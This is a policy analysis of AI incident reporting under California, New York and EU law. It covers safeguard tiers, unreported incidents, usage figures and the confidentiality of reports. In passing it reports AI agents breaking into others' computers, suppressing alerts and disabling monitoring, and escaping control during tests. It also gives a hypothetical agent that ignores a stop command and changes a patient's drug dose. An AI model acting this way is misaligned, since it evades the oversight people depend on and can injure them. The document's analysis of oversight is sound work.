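Developers can change a safeguard without releasing a new model. A filter is often a separate program that screens requests, so a company can replace it overnight while the model's name and version number stay the same. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, loosens its filter in March because of complaints that it blocks harmless requests, and tightens it again in May. An incident in April would match the January system card by model name and version, but that card would describe a stricter filter than the one in force at the time.

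The state laws require a new transparency report in March only if the loosened version counts as "substantially modified". Large developers set out in their frameworks how they decide this. A company that considers only changes to the model, and not to the filters around it, might publish nothing until its next release.

The European rules cover more changes, but not all. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened. Making a filter much looser would probably require an update. If a deliberate change requires an update, the signatory must complete the update before putting the change on the market.

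A stricter filter would not weaken the case for safety, so a developer could wait to report it until the update that signatories must give the Office every six months for their most capable models. Even that update is not required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, and a developer might argue that changing only a filter leaves all three the same. The European system is therefore more likely to record when protection got worse than when it improved, although calibration requires both dates.

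The updated Model Report includes a log with a version number and "the date of change". This seems to mean the date the report changed. If a developer installed a better filter on 20 March and described it in an update on 1 September, an analyst using the log could attribute five months of the new filter's results to the old one.

Testing causes a different problem, because developers sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, and outside testers may do the same with the developer's permission. Neither state counts giving a third party access to a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so the developer needn't publish a transparency report first. But if the model escaped control during a test and injured someone, the incident would still be reportable. An analyst would then have an incident report about a model with no public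 documents, or would find the documents of a later version with its filters restored.

Europe has a smaller version of the same gap. Signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before its release, but the first Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market. An incident report filed before then has to describe the safeguards without relying on a Model Report.

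### Tiers with different meanings

Even a report that named the tier would need interpretation. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 was a set of protections, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical are levels of dangerous capability, which determine the protections. "Critical" describes what Astra can do in cybersecurity and doesn't by itself identify the protections that a particular user faces. Because the rating covers only cybersecurity, it would be meaningless in a report about biological weapons.

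An analyst who pooled "third-level" models from different companies would be grouping models that share a label but may have different safeguards. The European Code doesn't solve this, because each signatory defines its own tiers in its own framework. Comparing the safeguards themselves is more promising. For example, several companies might use a filter that checks each request, even if they apply it to models at different tiers. The filters would differ in quality, but an analyst could at least ask the same question about each.

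Tiers also change over time within a company. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines its safeguard scheme, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic describes this version as a comprehensive rewrite built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

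While the pledge was in force, a model being above a capability threshold was some evidence that the matching safeguards were in place, because Anthropic had promised to stop if they weren't. After February 2026, this is weaker evidence. The company may still apply every safeguard, but analysts can't tell from the threshold alone and need a record of what it did.

Tier names can also be hard to match. Claude Opus 4 had AI Safety Level 3, while Anthropic judged Mythos 5 against CB-2. Before comparing their incidents, someone would have to establish which protections each model had. Counting every rewrite as a new tier would avoid false matches, but it would leave fewer incidents on each side of the comparison, which needs at least five to show anything.

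Developers can have good reasons to rewrite a policy, such as an unexpected attack or a test that proved too easy, so regulators shouldn't discourage it. An analyst mainly needs to know which version applied on a given day. Both state laws give large developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their frameworks. If a framework changed on 1 June, the new version might not be published until 1 July, and an incident investigator who checked the company's website on 15 June would find the old text. Neither law requires developers to keep old versions online after replacing them.

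### A better form

The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose would address several of these problems. It has compulsory fields for the model version and the report's stage, and the receiving authority gives each incident a number that links the first report to later ones. An optional field covers the deployment configuration, such as the system's level of autonomy and its access to outside tools.

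The form has no field for the safeguard tier, and safeguards share an optional free-text field with the system's "known limitations". The reporter must also tick suspected causes from a list that includes the data, the model, the user's behaviour and gaps in governance, but has no box for a safeguard that failed or was missing. One developer might tick "system issue" for a broken filter and another might tick "deployment context", so counting ticks would not show how many filters had broken.

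The paper's guidelines on monitoring are more helpful than its form. They recommend keeping a complete, time-stamped record of changes to a system, including model updates, deployment approvals, and changes to safety layers and tool access. They also recommend storing logs so that tampering is detectable. A developer with such a record could look up the safeguards in force on any date in minutes. Even an improved form would mostly collect guesses from developers who don't keep one.

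These are still only proposals, and New York is the most likely place to make them compulsory. Section 1429 in the New York State Senate text allows the new office to adopt rules to implement the Act and to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency. The examples are information from after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the delivery of developers' frameworks to the office, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive.

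A rule requiring a description of the safeguards after each incident would fit the first example closely. A rule requiring a copy of every new framework would give the office the archive that analysts lack. But the office has no duty to use this power, and any new requirement must be consistent with the Act's purpose. The better reading is that permission to "consider" a requirement includes permission to impose it, though a developer might argue otherwise. The same section authorises the office to make rules, and considering a requirement that it could never adopt would be pointless.

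The rule would also have to keep applying when a developer switches to federal reporting. A developer that follows a recognised federal standard satisfies New York's basic duty to report incidents, but the Act does not treat it as having satisfied every other duty. If the office made the safeguard description a separate duty, developers should still have to provide it after switching.

New York could also learn which safeguards are in force through the disclosure statement that every large frontier developer must file to operate in the state. Under the Act, the statement mainly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but it must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office could try to use that phrase to require a list of products with the safeguards for each. Developers must renew the statement when its information changes materially, so this would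 produce a dated history of safeguards. Developers could object, with some force, that the phrase covers only details of the same kind as names and addresses.

The European Commission could add the missing fields to its template, although a signatory might object that the Code doesn't require them. California would probably need a new statute to make these fields compulsory, but it could add them to its portal as voluntary questions.

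### A specimen report

A few extra fields would be enough to identify the safeguards. In the following invented case, a user with special access gets advice on making a poison and later injures someone. The developer has described the harm elsewhere in the report.

| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number and stage | 2027-014, follow-up report |
| Date of the model's output | 3 March 2027, known |
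| Date of the harm | 2 April 2027, known |
| Product and version | Model K, version 2.1 |
| User group | Verified chemistry researchers |
| Tier, kind of danger and policy version | Level 3, chemical weapons, policy 4.0 |
| Relevant safeguards on the date of the output | Request filter: switched off for this group. Conversation monitor: version 7, active |
| What happened to each safeguard | Request filter: absent. Conversation monitor: failed |

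An analyst could use this report without consulting any other document. The incident counts against the conversation monitor but not against the request filter, which had no chance to stop the user. It might also count against the developer's decision to trust this group. Both dates matter because, if the developer had replaced version 7 of the monitor with version 8 on 20 March, an analyst who had only the date of the harm would attribute the incident to version 8.

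For the last field, a regulator could offer a short list of answers, such as failed, bypassed, absent, worked and not yet known. Fixed answers would make reports from different companies easier to count, and "not yet known" would let a developer meet a 72-hour deadline without guessing. The follow-up report would have to replace that answer, so the fields work only if follow-up reports are compulsory.

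Developers might object that a description of missing filters would help attackers if it leaked. They could instead give each set of safeguards a code, file the full description once with the regulator, and put only the code in incident reports. This would also save work, because one description could cover every incident under the same set.

The developer would still decide whether to call a safeguard failed or absent, and it might choose "absent" if a failure would be embarrassing. The time-stamped log is the best check on that choice. If the log records that the request filter was running for chemistry researchers on 3 March, the developer can't honestly report that it had switched the filter off for them that day.

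## Unreported events and missing usage figures

A better reporting form would improve only the reports that developers send. Many harmful events will go unreported, and developers do not have to include in their reports how often people used the model without trouble. To calculate an incident rate, an analyst therefore has to estimate both the number of unreported events and the amount of usage.

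### Where events are lost

Suppose 100 events in a year meet a law's definition of a reportable incident, but only 15 are reported.

| Stage | How an event drops out | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody notices what the model did | 60 |
| Harm | The developer sees the model's output but never learns that someone was hurt | 30 |
| Cause | The developer learns of the injury but can't connect it to the model | 20 |
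| Judgement | The company decides that the event isn't reportable, or keeps it secret | 15 |

The reporting probability is 15%, the product of the shares of events that pass each stage (60%, 50%, 67% and 75%). If better monitoring raised the first share from 60% to 90%, reports would increase by half with no change in the number of harmful events. The stages can happen in a different order. For example, police might first tell a developer about an injury, and the developer would then search its logs.

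Incidents are hard to detect partly because the evidence is scattered. Sidhu and colleagues note that it may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model, so no single organisation sees it all. Keeping more records of conversations would help, but would also reduce users' privacy.

Even when a developer knows about both the conversation and the injury, it may dispute that one led to the other. For example, if a poisoner consulted two companies' chatbots and a chemistry textbook, each company could argue that the decisive advice came from another source.

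At the last stage, a company can decide not to report an incident, and nobody outside the company sees that decision. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, tried to limit this problem in its reporting order for automated vehicles. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the order defines a crash broadly, as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, so that companies make fewer subjective judgements. An AI developer has much more discretion not to report, because it has to judge whether a model's deception "materially increased catastrophic risk".

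### Failures that people find before monitors do

Some of the most detailed figures on detection come from ordinary service failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. It compared incidents in generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

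People, mainly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, and automated monitors found the rest. In the other services, people reported only 13.7%. One explanation is that 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of their monitors from older kinds of service. The monitors were less varied, with about 26 different monitors per 100 incidents they detected, compared with 74 in the other services. They also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

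These were service incidents rather than cases of misuse. The researchers studied a set of severe incidents in detail and classified 49.8% as degraded performance, 35.7% as failed deployments and 14.5% as invalid output. Malfunctioning content filters accounted for 3.8%, and some of those filters had blocked harmless requests rather than letting harmful ones through.

The 38.3% is also a share of the incidents that someone found, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed. People would probably report a smaller share of misuse incidents, because a user who gets the weapon instructions he wanted has no reason to complain, unlike a customer whose service stops working. Developers therefore depend more on monitors to find misuse than to find outages.

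When an agent breaks into another company's computers, that company may at least notice. Even so, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could also suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

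### The incentive to investigate

California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while New York's can start from a reasonable belief that one has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). This difference affects how much a developer gains by not investigating.

Suppose a hospital tells a developer that an agent running on the developer's model ignored a command to stop, changed a patient's drug dose and injured the patient. The developer could check its logs. In California, confirming the incident would start the 15-day reporting period, but a developer that never checked could argue that it had discovered nothing. In New York, the hospital's message alone might start the 72-hour reporting period, so the developer would gain less by not checking.

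New York's rule still doesn't require a developer to look for facts that nobody has sent it. Neither law sets a minimum standard for monitoring, so a company could keep few logs or build a weak monitor. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less, because a company that promised to review its logs daily could be fined for skipping a review.

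Developers also have good reasons to investigate. The same fault might cause a worse accident later, and ignoring a warning could look negligent in court. A court might even hold that a developer had "discovered" an incident once it received strong evidence of it, even if it chose not to investigate.

Companies have less to gain from not knowing about incidents under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which covers automated vehicles. The order defines a company as having notice of a crash once it receives an allegation from any source, including a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. NHTSA chose this rule to get reports while the evidence is fresh. The company must update its report if it receives new information, but it doesn't have to look for more. A similar rule for AI would bring in many mistaken reports, so analysts would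 need mandatory follow-ups to remove them from the count.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can log requests made through its own service, but it receives no data from copies run on other people's computers. It would probably learn of a serious misuse of those copies only from the police, journalists or researchers.

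California requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", according to the text on Counsel Stack. This seems to include incidents with a copy that someone else runs, so an open-weight developer may have to report events it cannot see. A cloud company that hosts the copy may have the logs, but the developer is the one required to report.

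It may also be unclear which safeguards were in force. A user can leave out a separate filter or retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Even a well-documented incident might then reveal little about the developer's original safeguards, except that users can remove them.

Usage is no easier to measure. Downloads are a poor substitute for usage figures, because one person may download a model and never run it, while a company may use a single download to serve a million customers. If an open-weight model has fewer reported incidents than a comparable hosted model, the most likely explanation is that its developer sees less of how it is used.

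### The costs of reporting and of silence

A developer that knows about a reportable event may still weigh the penalty for not reporting it against the trouble a report could cause. California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Lawmakers lowered the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

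Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that an unreported incident will come to light. In California, its expected fine is then at most $200,000, or 0.04% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. In the EU, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million, so its expected fine is up to €60 million. The EU penalty is much more likely to affect the decision to report.

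A report can lead to lawsuits, official investigations and bad publicity. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires New York's office to consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers under the Act. The Act creates no new right for private citizens to sue, and it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. But it leaves all remedies under other laws in place, so reporting gives a company no immunity.

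A company's disclosures can be used against it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own count of more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so a company can't assume that disclosing less is safer.

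Some developers may try to protect their reputation by disclosing more than the law requires. Reuters reported that OpenAI published a framework on 16 September 2026 promising to lean towards disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain. If a competitor discloses incidents more selectively, OpenAI's models could appear more dangerous simply because OpenAI publishes more.

### Reports from staff and the public

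Employees are best placed to know when a company has kept an incident quiet. California law protects employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a critical safety incident that they reasonably believe their employer failed to report, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who deal with the risk of such incidents.

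The protection generally excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack models to find weaknesses or to run safety tests. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum fine for failing to report the incident. An employee who loses their job can also sue for damages, which may deter a large company more than the fine.

Reports from the public can reveal harm that developers don't see. But many victims will never learn that a model was involved, and others will blame a model that had nothing to do with their injury.

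Regulators can use outside information to check companies' reporting. NHTSA reads police reports, media reports and consumer complaints to find crashes that companies should have reported. An AI regulator could do the same with public incident databases. Sidhu and colleagues describe these databases as drawing on submissions from the public and news stories. Neither source is likely to reveal an incident that left no visible victim.

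### Estimating the events that both sources missed

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose developers report 20 incidents and a regulator finds 15 in news stories and complaints from the public. Ten incidents are on both lists, so the regulator knows of 25 different ones. Developers reported 10 of the 15 incidents on the second list, or two-thirds. If they also reported two-thirds of all incidents, the true total is 30:

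estimated total = developer reports × second-source reports ÷ incidents on both lists

= 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

An estimated five incidents are therefore missing from both lists. Chance makes this estimate uncertain, and a 95% interval for the total number of incidents would run from the 25 known ones to about 36.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that appearing on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. This is rarely true, because a dramatic accident attracts journalists and is also hard for a developer to overlook. Suppose there are 60 incidents, 20 conspicuous and 40 hidden. If each source finds 80% of the conspicuous incidents and 10% of the hidden ones, each list will have about 20 incidents, with about 13 on both. The estimated total is about 30, half the true number.

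Whistleblower reports cause the opposite error. Employees have most reason to contact the authorities about incidents their company has not reported, so few incidents will be on both lists. LawAI points out that a company has an incentive to tell its staff when it has reported an incident, to prevent needless reports. This would reduce the overlap further. If employees reported five incidents and developers had reported only one of them, the formula would give 20 × 5 ÷ 1, or 100 incidents. Whistleblower reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much companies conceal, although they can prove that a particular company concealed something.

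The two lists must also cover the same kinds of events. In California, an analyst would have to remove thefts of model weights that caused only a loss of property, because the whistleblower provisions cover them but the developers' reporting duty doesn't.

Matching reports is difficult when each contains little more than a date and a short description. If an analyst missed two of the ten matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 30 to between 37 and 38. In California, companies report to the Office of Emergency Services and employees may go to the attorney general, so somebody would also have to combine the two sets of reports.

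The method is almost useless for small counts. If one list has three incidents and the other has two, the estimated total is six when one incident appears on both lists and three when two do. If no incident appears on both, the formula gives no estimate.

With more incidents, capture-recapture could correct comparisons between safeguard tiers for unequal reporting probabilities. An analyst would estimate each tier's reporting probability from the share of incidents in a second source that developers had also reported. The best second source would be a random sample of developers' logs, selected by independent reviewers who did not know what the companies had reported. Even this sample would miss harm that leaves no trace in the logs, and almost all harm from open-weight models.

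### Usage figures in the three laws

None of the three laws requires regular figures on how much people use each model under each set of safeguards. The two state laws don't require usage figures in incident reports or in the transparency reports that developers publish with new models. The New York State Senate's text also doesn't list them among the contents of a large developer's disclosure statement.

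The European Code's list of items for an incident report has no usage figure either. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission can consider a model's number of registered users when it decides whether to classify the model as a systemic risk, which would give its provider extra duties. But this doesn't give analysts a monthly record of use. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the Union, but that figure covers a whole service, which may run several models.

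The figures that companies publish voluntarily also lack a usable denominator for incident rates. OpenAI has published weekly user numbers for ChatGPT, but a user might send anywhere from one request to thousands, and the numbers aren't broken down by model or safeguard. Anthropic has published research on what people use its Claude models for, but mostly as percentages of conversations, without the total needed to convert them into counts.

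The breakdown of use by tier can reverse a comparison of incident rates. Suppose a company offers two models in one product and reports six incidents in the lower safeguard tier and two in the higher. If each tier handles half the requests, the lower tier's incident rate is three times the higher tier's. If the lower tier handles three-quarters of the requests, the rates are equal. If it handles nine-tenths, the higher tier's rate is three times the lower tier's. An analyst who knows only the product's total use can't tell which tier has the higher rate, or whether the rates are equal.

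Developers of hosted models could usually supply the breakdown. Many bill business customers by the amount of text a model processes, so they need detailed usage records. They would have to add the safeguards in force at the time, which is harder if they don't record when they change their filters.

### Crash reports without mileage

Under its order on automated vehicles, the US regulator NHTSA separates reports by type of technology but does not collect data on how much the vehicles are used. NHTSA first issued the order in 2021, and the third amendment has applied since 16 June 2025. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep that version unchanged for now, although it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

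Companies must report certain crashes if automated driving or driver assistance was in use at the time of the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. They need to report a crash involving driver assistance only if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a *vulnerable road user*, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, they must also report crashes where a vehicle had to be towed, and many that caused only property damage.

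These different thresholds make the totals misleading. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance. Counting only the serious crashes that companies must report within five days would reverse the order, with about 2,810 for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance. The three AI laws avoid this problem because their definitions of an incident are the same for every safeguard tier.

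Neither pair of totals shows which technology is safer. Manufacturers have installed driver assistance in millions of vehicles, but NHTSA doesn't require companies to report fleet sizes or mileage, so it has not adjusted its published counts for how much each technology is used. When members of the public proposed changes to the order in 2026, NHTSA declined to add total mileage because this would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies.

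Researchers can still use the reports to study the circumstances of crashes, such as the type of road or what the vehicle hit. They can also calculate a crash rate for a company that publishes its mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on similar roads. However, they have to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, and they can't calculate a rate for a company that keeps its mileage private.

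Even the division by technology has been unreliable. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. NHTSA is working with them to correct this, and its charts leave out reports in which the type of system is unclear. AI developers could similarly assign incidents to the wrong safeguard tier, especially if customers with special access used a model under its ordinary name.

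NHTSA also used to require companies with no crashes to file a monthly report saying so, which was a statement that someone could check. The 2025 amendment ended this requirement. The change saved paperwork, but now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

New York could avoid this gap through its power to consider additional reporting requirements. Its office might ask each developer for a monthly usage return, even for months with no known incidents. A line in the return could read: "Model K, version 2.1, safeguard set C, March 2027, 400 million requests, no known incidents." For an open-weight model, the developer would have to enter "unknown" for use outside its own service.

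## Confidentiality and the published summaries

A monthly usage return would help the officials who received it, but outsiders might never see it. The three laws keep incident reports from the public, and the summaries the two states will publish may leave out most of what an analyst needs.

### Who may read a report

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, along with employees' reports and developers' assessments of the risk from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can therefore refuse a journalist's or an academic's request for them. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES or the state's attorney general send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but they must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and a developer's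 cybersecurity.

California justified this secrecy in section 6 of SB 53 on the grounds that publishing the documents might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Section 6 doesn't mention trade secrets, although other parts of the Act protect them.

New York also exempts incident reports from disclosure, but its new office can share them more widely. The New York State Senate text lets the office transfer them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The office may consider trade secrets and security first, but doesn't have to. The exemption doesn't mention usage returns, so a developer that wanted to keep a return confidential would probably have to rely on New York's general protection for trade secrets.

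In the EU, Article 55(3) of the AI Act applies the confidentiality rules of *Article 78* to whatever a provider submits under Article 55. Those rules require everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, investigations and public security, among other interests. Authorities may still exchange information with each other and issue warnings. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

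A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, partly because a company can often block access just by claiming a trade secret. This criticism has some force, since Article 78 contains no procedure for testing such a claim. The post also objects that regulators may disclose information only when this is "strictly necessary", but in the enacted text that phrase limits the data that authorities may *request*.

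Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This could seriously hinder calibration, which needs many years of records because incidents are rare. If the AI Office collected a report only to check that a developer had dealt with one incident, it might have to delete the report when it closed the case. It could reduce this risk by stating from the start that it also collects reports to assess how well safeguards work.

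None of these rules gives independent researchers access to the reports. A researcher might see some of them by working for a regulator. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the AI Office appoint outside experts to help it supervise the AI systems under its exclusive authority, and Article 78 would bind those experts to secrecy. But they would work on the Office's questions and could not freely publish their findings.

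The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks, including how well the platforms' measures against those risks work. This is close to calibration, but Articles 55 and 78 of the AI Act provide no similar access.

| | California | New York | EU, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public request a report? | No, exempt from the public records law | No, exempt from the freedom of information law | No, confidential under Article 78 |
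| Who else in government may receive it? | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | Other governmental entities | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
| Is there a route for independent researchers? | None in the Act | None in the Act | None in Article 55 or 78 |
| Must officials produce an annual summary? | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 | Not under Article 55 or 78 |

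### The annual summaries

Each state's summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents officials have reviewed since the previous summary. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Neither law specifies what officials should count. A summary could give the number of incidents without breaking them down by cause, model or safeguard tier. The laws also don't specify whose identities should be "anonymized". The term presumably covers developers, but officials could read it as covering only victims and employees.

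Counting incidents by the date of review can distort comparisons between years. If an incident happened in November 2027 and officials reviewed it in February 2028, it would appear in the later summary. An apparent rise in incidents might only mean that officials had cleared a backlog. Officials may also review reports from the public, so a total could mix these with developers' reports.

The summaries go to the governor and legislators, but the public should also be able to obtain them, because the secrecy provisions cover the incident reports, not the summaries. California's attorney general must produce a separate annual summary of employees' reports, also starting in January 2027. If a developer and one of its employees reported the same incident, it could appear in both summaries, and outsiders would have no way to tell that it was the same incident.

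California does not appear to have announced any counts. In August 2026, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page gave no number of reports received, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed no report on AI incidents. The first summary may contain very little. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 53 sets a high bar for reportable incidents. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident that summer. A low number in January would therefore be poor evidence that safeguards had worked.

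Later summaries may count more incidents. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to turn them into law.

The AI Office could publish totals without revealing the secrets that Article 78 protects. The Omnibus already requires it to publish certain enforcement decisions about AI systems under its exclusive authority, including the names of the parties. But these decisions are a poor substitute for a list of incidents, because a safeguard can fail at a company that has complied with every rule.

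### Six reports from four developers

Suppose a state office receives six incident reports in a year from four developers and wants to sort the reports by safeguard tier. The names below are invented.

| Tier named in the report | Developer that uses this name | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | Company A | 2 |
| Red | Company A | 1 |
| Guarded | Company B | 1 |
| Band 4 | Company C | 1 |
| Restricted | Company D | 1 |

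The office would remove the second column before publishing the table, but readers could easily restore it. Tier names usually appear in the safety frameworks that large developers publish, and New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

A cell with one incident can reveal the safeguard tier as well as the company's name. If newspapers had reported that a model from Company D injured a factory worker, readers could infer that this was the "Restricted" incident and learn which tier of safeguards had been in force.

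Statistical agencies often hide small cells to prevent this. If the office hid every cell with a single incident, only Amber's two incidents would remain. Readers could no longer compare Amber with Red, the only two tiers that belong to the same company.

Hiding the cells might not work. If the office published the total of six, readers could subtract Amber's two and see that the four hidden cells contained four incidents. Anyone who knew that the office hid only cells with exactly one incident could fill them all in. To prevent this, the office could also hide the zeros, so that readers couldn't tell a zero from a one, or it could withhold the total.

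None of this would conceal Company A. No other company calls a tier "Amber", so the name would identify the company whether two incidents or twenty appeared under it.

### Whether anyone has the job of analysing safeguards

Officials don't face this problem because they can read the full reports, compare Amber with Red and ask Company A how much people used each model. They can sometimes also obtain facts that no incident report contains. For example, California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But a comparison needs regular figures from every developer, which an investigation of one company can't provide.

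No official body appears to be explicitly required to measure how well safeguard tiers work. Cal OES must review developers' reports and summarise them, which it could do without asking whether a filter had failed. California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence every year, but only to recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature and governor can act on what they learn, but they are unlikely to calculate incident rates themselves.

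New York's office has more scope. Its annual summary must include any information the office "deems relevant to frontier model safety" and any changes to the Act that it recommends. This could easily include a comparison of safeguard tiers, but the office decides what is relevant, so it could ignore the subject for years without breaking the law.

The AI Office supervises developers and can evaluate their models to investigate systemic risks. It has the strongest reason to study safeguards, because it also receives the Model Reports that describe them. But it mainly checks whether a particular provider complies with the Act. Comparing tiers across providers would be a research project, and the Office would have to find staff and time for it.

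### Pooling the records

Analysts would gain a lot from combining the three sets of reports because each place has so few incidents, but the rules on transfers make this difficult.

New York could send its reports to California, which is clearly a governmental entity. It is doubtful whether California could send its reports to New York, because its list of recipients includes "appropriate state agencies", which in a California statute most naturally means California's own agencies. The AI Office would need a confidentiality agreement before sharing its reports, and Article 78 refers to the regulators of other *countries*, so it is unclear whether an American state's office would qualify.

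The federal government is the most obvious place to combine all three sets. California's law names it as a recipient, New York's law allows the transfer, and the EU could share reports with a federal regulator under a suitable agreement. But a federal office would have to be willing to do this, and in September 2026 CalMatters considered federal regulation of AI unlikely.

Reports could also become less confidential when they are shared with another government. California's exemption applies only to its own public records law, so if a federal agency received a report, the developer would depend on the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act. Those protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information but might not cover everything in the report. Similarly, New York exempts transferred reports from its own freedom of information law, but not from California's.

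Even an analyst with all the reports would have to identify the duplicates. Suppose California receives four reports, New York four and the AI Office five. These 13 reports might describe 13 incidents, or only five if every incident reported to the states was also reported in the EU. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has enacted a law on incident reporting, so a fourth set of reports may follow.

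Duplicate reports can make a comparison of tiers look far more conclusive than it is. Suppose that two tiers have equal exposure and that only two incidents occur, both in the lower tier. If the tiers are equally safe, the chance that both incidents fall in the lower tier is 25%. If the developers report both incidents in all three places and an analyst counts them as six, the apparent chance falls to (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%, which would look like strong evidence that the higher tier is safer.

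Differences between the reporting laws also distort comparisons between types of safeguard. All three laws require a report when a loss of control seriously injures someone, but weapons advice that leads to one serious injury may be reportable only in the EU. One incident of each kind could therefore produce three reports about controls on agents and one about a weapons filter.

The American reports may contain too little detail for reliable matching. Developers could solve this by giving each incident a reference number and using it in every report, though none of the three laws requires them to. The offices could then compare the numbers to find duplicates without exchanging the confidential reports.

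A shared format would also help. The European Commission wrote in its draft guidance for high-risk systems that incident monitoring under the AI Act should align where possible with the OECD's reporting framework. However, two reports in the same format can still describe the same incident.

### What secrecy protects

A detailed incident report can be dangerous. If it explains how an attacker got weapons instructions past a filter, anyone who reads it can try the same method. The danger may continue after the developer fixes its filter, because other companies' filters may have the same weakness.

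Secrecy may also encourage developers to be candid, for example by admitting that an engineer ignored a warning. But it protects them less from the state than from newspapers and competitors, because reports can still reach the attorneys general who enforce the two state laws.

A government can publish more. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, releases data on individual crashes of automated vehicles with the manufacturers' names, and companies still report because the law requires it. But it lets them claim confidentiality for the description of the crash, the version of the driving software, and whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for. Those details would be very useful for judging a particular version of the software. Naming the company, which California and New York apparently intend to avoid, may therefore be less sensitive than publishing the technical facts.

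Incident reports could expose trade secrets, since a description of a filter's design could help a competitor and monthly usage figures could reveal which products are selling. The mere fact that a safeguard failed seems less likely to be a trade secret, although companies may well claim that it is.

The main argument for wider access is that outsiders could check the officials' work. An office might miss an error in its analysis or avoid a conclusion that would embarrass a company it had recently approved of. In SB 53's findings, the legislature calls "public-facing information sharing" a key instrument of transparency, which is hard to reconcile with a summary that gives only a total.

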